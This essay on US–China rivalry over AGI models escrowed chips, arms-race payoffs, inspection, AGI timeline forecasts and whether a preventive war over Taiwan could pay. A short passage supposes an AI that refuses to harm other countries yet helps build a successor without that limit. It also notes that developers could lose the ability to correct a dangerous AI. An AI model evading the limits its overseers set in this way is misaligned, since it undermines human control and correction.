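In a fairly practical version of escrow, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement would not need an end date, so the United States could not simply wait to get the chips back before attacking. But the chips would have to be worth a great deal, and the host would need the courage to act against a state with AGI.

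The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. A participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule that disabled American data centres or weapons would be far more drastic. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a rule today, and doubt whether it should.

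Limits written into one AI system may not carry over to its successors. An AI that refuses to help trample other countries might still help build another that doesn't. Developers could try to make each system pass the rule on to the next, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. If they succeeded, they might also lose the ability to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be dangerous.

Some reassurances could alarm a rival. If the Pentagon announced tighter oversight of secret weapons invented by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that it was close to having such weapons.

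Patell and Guest think restraint is very hard to prove if China is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful if China has doubts. Suppose China would lose a fifth as much in a preventive war as it would if the United States gained this advantage and attacked. China would then gain from fighting only if it saw more than a 20% chance of such an attack. Suppose also that it put the chance that AGI can give such an advantage at 50%, the chance that the United States would get there first at 50%, and the chance that the United States would then attack at 40%. The combined chance would be 10%. If new evidence raised the first two figures to 90%, the combined chance would be 32%, and the United States would have to bring China's estimate of the third below about 25% to remove the motive for war.

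The promise might also need to last only for a while, since China could expect to catch up. But it would not cover Taiwan, because Washington could respect China's survival and still use its power to keep Taiwan separate permanently. China's nuclear weapons already give it some protection against threats to its survival, so the promise would reassure Beijing most about the danger it is already best defended against. To reduce the motive for a war over Taiwan, Washington would also need to reassure Beijing about the island's status, for instance by opposing formal independence, as Swaine recommends.

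### When both sides would slow down

The two governments could instead limit how fast they develop AI. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models this choice for two equal countries. Each picks a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c when AGI arrives, to represent the added risk of catastrophe. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

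A country that accelerates alone increases its expected reward, before the shared cost, by

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If this is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. If it is smaller than c, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same.

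For example, let A be 100, B 40 and x 30%, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 12 before the shared cost.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 5 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 55 each |
| One accelerates | 77 for it, 53 for the other | 67 for it, 43 for the other |

With a cost of 5, each country is tempted to cheat. With a cost of 15, neither wants to accelerate alone, but a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 40% if the cost is 30.

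Sharing the benefits of AGI would also make restraint easier. If the cost is 5 and the country that comes second expects more than 75 instead of 40, there is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The leader would have to make its offer credible, and sharing AI as it develops would be more convincing than promising to share it later. But sharing would bring back Fearon's problem, since the rival could use what it received to demand more.

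Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each year, until AGI arrives, whether to cooperate or race. If the countries knew the final year, each would cheat in that year, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the year before, or in any earlier year. When the date is uncertain, each country can deter the other from cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. This works if many years are likely to pass before AGI and the countries gain more in those years by cooperating than by racing.

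Without such threats, shorter timelines make restraint harder. Suppose each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, and the shared cost is 5. For restraint to be stable, the normal pace must give a country a higher annual payoff than accelerating alone would. The difference must be at least 0.6 if AGI takes 12 years on average and at least 3.5 if it takes 3, because a shorter wait leaves fewer years for the gains to add up.

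Root (2026) is less optimistic about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root first models a single choice between cooperation and sabotage by the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated choices or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI, loss of control, or the spread of dangerous systems to others. The two models differ on whether repetition helps, but in both of them a large shared danger gives rivals a reason to hold back.

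Both governments would have to believe in that danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments judge it alike, which is doubtful, and that they have equal chances and equal rewards. China might reasonably refuse an agreement that froze an American lead. Some experts oppose any slowdown. Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that developing AGI faster could make relations more stable.

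### What inspectors would have to find

A threat to punish cheating works only if the other side detects the cheating in time. In the example with a shared cost of 5, suppose neither pace earns more in the years before AGI. Restraint is then stable if the chance that AGI arrives before anyone detects the cheating is below 42%. Inspectors would have about six and a half years to detect it if the average wait for AGI is 12 years, but only about 19 months if the average wait is 3 years. These figures assume that accelerating does not bring AGI closer. If secret work cut the average wait from 3 years to 18 months, inspectors would have only about 10 months.

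They would have to establish, according to Patell and Guest, that the AI systems they know about have the agreed limits and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. Ruling out unknown systems may require them to track large amounts of compute throughout a country, so that nobody can train a system in a secret data centre. Checking a system once would not be enough, because someone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to ignore its limits.

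Inspection would be intrusive and could help a rival learn how the best systems work. An agreement on pace would also be hard to verify, because a laboratory can accelerate inside a declared data centre by moving engineers and chips from safety research to more powerful models. To detect this, inspectors would need records of how the laboratory used its chips, which companies would be reluctant to provide.

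Threats of sabotage are a poor substitute for inspection. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that they are not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry them out without using nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparations that don't need China's consent. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

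In September 2025 Swaine complained that Washington and Beijing had no strategic dialogue aimed at concrete results. A year later the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. Talks alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a country planning to cheat would give the same assurances as an honest one. Talks could help more if both governments thought the shared danger was large, because each would then want to hold back and would mainly need to know that the other did too. Officials could also use the meetings to agree on what inspectors may see and learn whether their reassurances are working.

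### What both sides could lose

The musical-chairs premise that one side's gain is the other's loss is true of the countries' rank, but much less true of how much each would have. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the country that comes second still benefits from AGI, and a race leaves both worse off than mutual restraint does. A war over Taiwan would also harm both countries. Kavanagh warns that each side could lose dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft, and that global economic damage could reach tens of trillions of dollars.

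A government might still care about little except its rank. One way to model this is to subtract some fraction of the rival's payoff from each country's own. In the example above, countries that ignore each other's payoffs will hold back if the shared cost is more than 12. If they subtract a quarter of the rival's payoff, the cost has to be more than 20, and if they subtract half, more than 36. If they subtract all of it, no shared cost is large enough, because an equal loss to the rival offsets each country's own loss.

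Few governments could hold that last view consistently, since it implies that a disaster that destroys both countries leaves neither worse off. In the example, a race would on average wipe out everything the two countries stood to gain if it brought a shared loss of 70. Even countries that subtracted 70% of the rival's payoff would then prefer mutual restraint. The premise is therefore weakest where loss of control is likely. It is stronger in the dispute over who governs Taiwan, which Beijing and Taipei cannot both win, though a war could still leave the winner with less than it had before.

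## How the answer depends on when AGI arrives

Forecasters' dates for AGI differ by more than twenty years, and some forecasts moved sharply during 2026. An earlier date can favour either fighting now or waiting, depending on how dangerous waiting is.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI. They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

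Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

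A simpler calculation that the group published in August shows how much such dates depend on the assumed rate of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 100%, and expected the gain to double every five months. He thought companies would rather give up their programmers than their AI once it made coding about 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach that point in spring 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested, AI would reach it in late 2027.

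Other forecasts are much later, partly because they define AGI differently. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, while *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

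The last column of the table converts each forecast into an average wait from late 2026, assuming a constant arrival rate.

| Forecast | What would have to exist | Date | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 1 to 3 years |
| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | about 8 years |
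| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | AI better than humans at nearly all tasks | 50% chance by 2047 | about 30 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 | about 47 years |

The last wait is so long because an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of it before 2050, means only a 40% chance by 2050.

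The later forecasts come from groups with poor recent records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if stretched to between six and 18 months. Inc. Russia reported that one of these leaders, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, has raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. However, 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, and people who underestimated progress on test scores could still be right that the last human skills will take decades to automate.

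Some evidence also counts against the shortest forecasts. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual tests favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's figures on the length of real research tasks that its systems complete with 80% reliability. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's findings about Anthropic, so each side could be right about the company it studied.

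The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In August, Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the November forecast, still gave a 20% chance that AI would not have automated even coding by January 2035. A planner therefore has reason to take seriously the possibility that AGI arrives within three years, but cannot rule out a wait of several decades.

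### Combining the two chances

A government can compare acting early with waiting by combining two probabilities from the musical-chairs model. A gain lasts until AGI arrives with probability h/(h + k), and war breaks out before AGI arrives with probability w/(w + h), where h, k and w are again the yearly chances of AGI arriving, of the gain disappearing and of war.

Suppose that acting now carries a 30% chance of a great-power war and otherwise settles the dispute. Let W be the loss from such a war, and G the value of the gain if it still holds when AGI arrives. Acting is worth

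G × h/(h + k) − 0.30W,

and waiting is worth

−W × w/(w + h).

Acting therefore pays if

G/W > (0.30 − w/(w + h)) / (h/(h + k)).

The right side is the threshold the gain has to exceed, as a fraction of the loss from a great-power war. The table gives this threshold for a gain that lasts five years on average (k = 1/5).

| Average wait for AGI | Bar if waiting carries a 2% yearly risk of war | Bar if the yearly risk is 0.5% |
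|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 12 years | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 30 years | below zero | 1.19 |

With a yearly risk of 2% and a wait of 30 years, the chance of war before AGI is 37.5%, which is higher than the 30% risk of acting now, so acting would be better even if it gained nothing. A shorter wait removes that reason to act. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, waiting is fairly safe whenever AGI arrives, and a shorter wait mainly makes a five-year gain more likely to last until AGI. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the case for acting early when waiting is dangerous and strengthen it when waiting is fairly safe.

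At 2% a year, the bar peaks at about 0.43 when AGI is six or seven years away. It hardly differs between waits of 3 and 12 years, but changes much more between 12 and 30.

All the inputs are illustrative, and changing one can reverse the result. If acting carried a 60% chance of war instead of 30%, and the yearly risk were 2%, the bar would be 0.87 for a wait of 3 years, 1.38 for 12 and 1.58 for 30. Shorter timelines would then lower the bar even though waiting was dangerous. But even with AGI three years away, the gain would have to be nearly as large as the harm from a great-power war.

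The formula also overstates the case for acting early in two ways. First, it counts the gain even if acting leads to war. If war would destroy the gain, every positive bar should be divided by 0.7, which raises 0.36 to 0.52. Second, it assumes that acting does not delay AGI, but a war over Taiwan probably would, leaving more time for the gain to disappear. G also has to account for the chance that AGI would not permanently set the ranking of states or would escape human control.

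The yearly risk of war means different things to the two governments. For Washington, it is mainly the risk that China attacks Taiwan. Beijing should count only wars it would not choose, such as one that began with an accident or a Taiwanese declaration of independence. Manifold's odds of roughly 10% a year are for a Chinese invasion, so they mostly measure what Beijing might decide. Beijing's own figure for w should be much lower, so short timelines are more likely to lower the bar for Beijing than for Washington.

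With a yearly risk of 10% and a wait of 12 years, the formula implies that Washington should accept a 30% risk of war now, but only if some American action would settle the dispute for good, and no such action is obvious. American leaders can more plausibly reduce the yearly risk by making an invasion harder. With the same wait, cutting that risk from 2% to 0.5% would raise the threshold for a gamble from 0.36 to 0.83.

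### What leaders believe

Leaders will decide based on when they expect AGI to arrive, which may differ from what forecasters tell them. According to Transformer, it became popular in American policy circles under President Biden to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. His administration tried to slow China by restricting its supply of chips.

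President Trump's advisers have been divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks (not the Asia specialist quoted earlier), then the White House's lead official on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. On that view, selling chips abroad can help the United States win. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent plan to reach AGI first. These statements and decisions predate METR's report on Anthropic, and American officials may have changed their minds since.

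Chinese policy puts less emphasis on AGI. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not pooled the country's compute into one project, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Several prominent Chinese scientists also think that AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world, so larger language models would not be enough.

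The evidence has limits. Transformer's article argues that the American industry has overstated the race, so it stresses signs that China is not racing. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, recalls that while he was at the Pentagon, officials noticed *The Master Algorithm*, a book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi during his 2018 New Year address. This shows at most that Xi wanted people to think he took AI seriously. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that China had not yet begun the national push for AGI that its scenario predicted for mid-2026, though its forecasters say they are not experts on China.

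Rendall and colleagues argue that disbelief in superintelligence may reduce the risk of preventive war, since a government will not start a war to prevent something it dismisses as science fiction. But the same complacency may lead the government to neglect the danger that AI escapes control. They compare this complacency with attitudes toward nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have encouraged governments to act as if deterrence could never fail.

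In the model, doubting that AGI is near greatly raises the bar for acting early. Suppose a Chinese leader faces a 0.5% yearly risk of war and is unsure whether the average wait for AGI is 3 years or 30. If the leader gives the shorter wait a 10% chance, the bar is about 0.95. If a striking demonstration raised that chance to 80%, the bar would fall to about 0.50, even with no change in China's army or the true date of AGI.

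An American leader who faced a yearly risk of 2% would respond in the opposite way. The bar would be below zero at 10%, because the long wait would be dangerous, and 0.34 at 80%. The same news could therefore make patience more attractive in Washington and less attractive in Beijing.

Disbelief in near-term AGI is also an unreliable protection against war. Beall, a former Pentagon official, said in May 2025 that many people in Washington were unaware of the possibility or discounted it. He warned that governments might feel more tempted to start a war as they recognised it, and that talk of bombing data centres was already spreading. If leaders came to believe in AGI only shortly before it arrived, they would have little time to negotiate safeguards that more worried governments might have started negotiating years earlier.

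### Whether haste would help

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries that the ambiguous years before AGI are dangerous, and concludes that governments might be safer if AGI came sooner. She starts from the *security dilemma*, in which a state that arms for its own protection makes its rivals feel less safe. The dilemma is worse when rivals can't tell what a new capability does. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

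Progress in AI is also hard to observe, but Kreps thinks AGI could reduce the confusion once it existed. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and estimate, for example, how a blockade would affect each country's politics or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. If rivals tested their plans on separate systems with similar assumptions, they might at least agree on what was likely to happen.

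Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. Competition encourages companies to take less care, and he reports that developers once held back new models for many months but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He fears that military automation could lead to a *flash war*, in which both sides' systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. He also fears pre-emptive war because of speed. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of communicating in a crisis, but AI could change the strategic position within weeks or months.

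In the musical-chairs model, the chance of war before AGI depends only on the yearly risk of war multiplied by the average wait for AGI. At a risk of 2% a year, halving the wait from 12 years to 6 would reduce the chance of war from 19% to 11%. If the faster pace also doubled the yearly risk to 4%, the chance would still be 19%. Kreps is therefore right about the period before AGI only if the yearly risk stays below double its original level when the wait is halved. Neither she nor Brundage offers a measurement that would settle this.

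Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, little of Kreps's ambiguous period is left to shorten. Kreps's timeline would give governments time to agree on the safety standards and inspections that Brundage recommends.

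Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress through published tests and the size of their computing clusters. She admits that a country that revealed its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival did not. A race would give both countries more reason for secrecy, so they might get the speed she wants without the openness that is supposed to make it safe. Moving faster would then add to the danger Brundage describes without removing much of the countries' confusion about each other's progress. Governments could make progress more visible without accelerating it, and so address her concern at less risk.

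### Rules for choosing without a date

One way to decide is by expected value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a Chinese planner gives equal weight to average waits for AGI of 3 and 30 years, with a yearly risk of war of 0.5%. Acting early then has the higher expected value if the gain is worth more than 0.59 of the loss from a great-power war. A gain worth 0.7 of that loss would be enough. But if the planner gives the shorter wait only a 25% chance, the threshold rises to 0.75 and waiting is better. For a gain of 0.7, the decision changes when the chance of the shorter wait is about 31%. Reasonable forecasters disagree enough to fall on both sides of that figure, so expected value is a weak basis for starting a war.

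A government can instead plan for the worst case. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders rarely get to choose their problems. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had not prepared for the hardest crises those trends could produce. Chorev and Predd want leaders to prepare for a crisis over AI this decade, whether or not they expect AGI soon.

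This is good advice about preparation, since an unused plan does little harm, but it doesn't give clear guidance on whether to start a war. At worst, waiting might lead to permanent domination by a rival, and attacking might lead to nuclear war. A leader who looks only at worst cases has to decide which of these is worse while ignoring how likely each is. *Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warns that officials could reason as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. If both governments assumed the worst about each other, each would see the other's precautions as preparations to attack.

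A third rule is to prefer choices that have tolerable results whenever AGI arrives. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman propose a version of this rule in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, 2026). They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. A government should test each policy in the world it thinks most likely, then ask whether the policy would work in the others, whether it could be reversed, and how much damage it would do if the first guess was wrong.

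Some policies that look cautious fail this test. Export controls are useful when breakthroughs are hard to copy, but Sullivan and Feldman think the controls could harm American efforts to spread the country's technology abroad if copying is easy and AI stops short of superintelligence. Delivering anti-ship missiles and drones to Taiwan quickly does better, because they would make an invasion harder whether AGI came in 2028 or 2050. Work on AI safety and regular contact between the two governments would also do better. New chip factories would come too late to help if AGI arrived in 2028, but they would do little harm.

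An early war does badly by this standard. It is worthwhile only if AGI comes soon enough for the gain to last, AGI then makes the ranking permanent, and somebody keeps control of it. If any of these conditions fails, the attacker has suffered the losses of a war for a much smaller gain. Waiting does badly mainly if AGI comes soon and gives a rival a lasting and decisive advantage. Zvi applies the same standard to AI plans in general. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

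### Mistakes a government cannot undo

Under the three rules, a government makes the decision only once. In practice, a government that waits can reconsider next year, while one that has started a war cannot return to its earlier position. Waiting is therefore worth more than the earlier formula implies if the government expects to learn more about when AGI will arrive.

Suppose the Chinese planner gives equal weight to the two forecasts and values the gain at 0.7 of the loss from a great-power war. Acting now is better than never acting by 0.152 of that loss if the average wait for AGI is 3 years, and worse by 0.070 if it is 30 years. Averaged over the two forecasts, acting now is better by 0.041.

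Now suppose that the planner could wait a year, learn which forecast was right, and act only if it was the shorter one. There is a 50% chance that it is, and then about a 71% chance that neither AGI nor war has come in the meantime. The plan is worth

0.5 × 0.71 × 0.152 = 0.054,

which is more than the 0.041 from acting now. Waiting for the evidence remains the better plan if the evidence comes within about 22 months. After that, the danger that AGI arrives first outweighs the benefit of avoiding an unnecessary war.

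Recent experience suggests that useful evidence can arrive within that time, though some of it has suggested earlier dates and some later ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August the group found that progress was running at about 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. By November it thought that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. A government that had started a war based on any one of these estimates would soon have had reason to doubt the date.

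Waiting can also be a permanent mistake, because if AGI gave the United States a decisive advantage, a Chinese government that had waited might never get another chance to change the result. Brundage warns that the position could shift within weeks, which suggests that clear evidence would come too late. If the planner were sure that the average wait was only 3 years, they would have nothing left to learn about the forecast, so the argument for delay would have to rest on the losses a war would bring and on doubts about what AGI would do.

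A great-power war would kill people and destroy factories whatever happened to AI afterwards, but the permanent loss from waiting occurs only if AGI comes soon, if it overcomes nuclear deterrence or otherwise makes the ranking of states permanent, and if the leading state uses its advantage against its rival. If a planner gave each of these conditions a 50% chance, independently of the others, waiting would have a 12.5% chance of causing that loss. The planner could still decide to fight if the loss seemed large enough, but would have to accept a 30% chance of a great-power war to avoid a 12.5% chance of domination.
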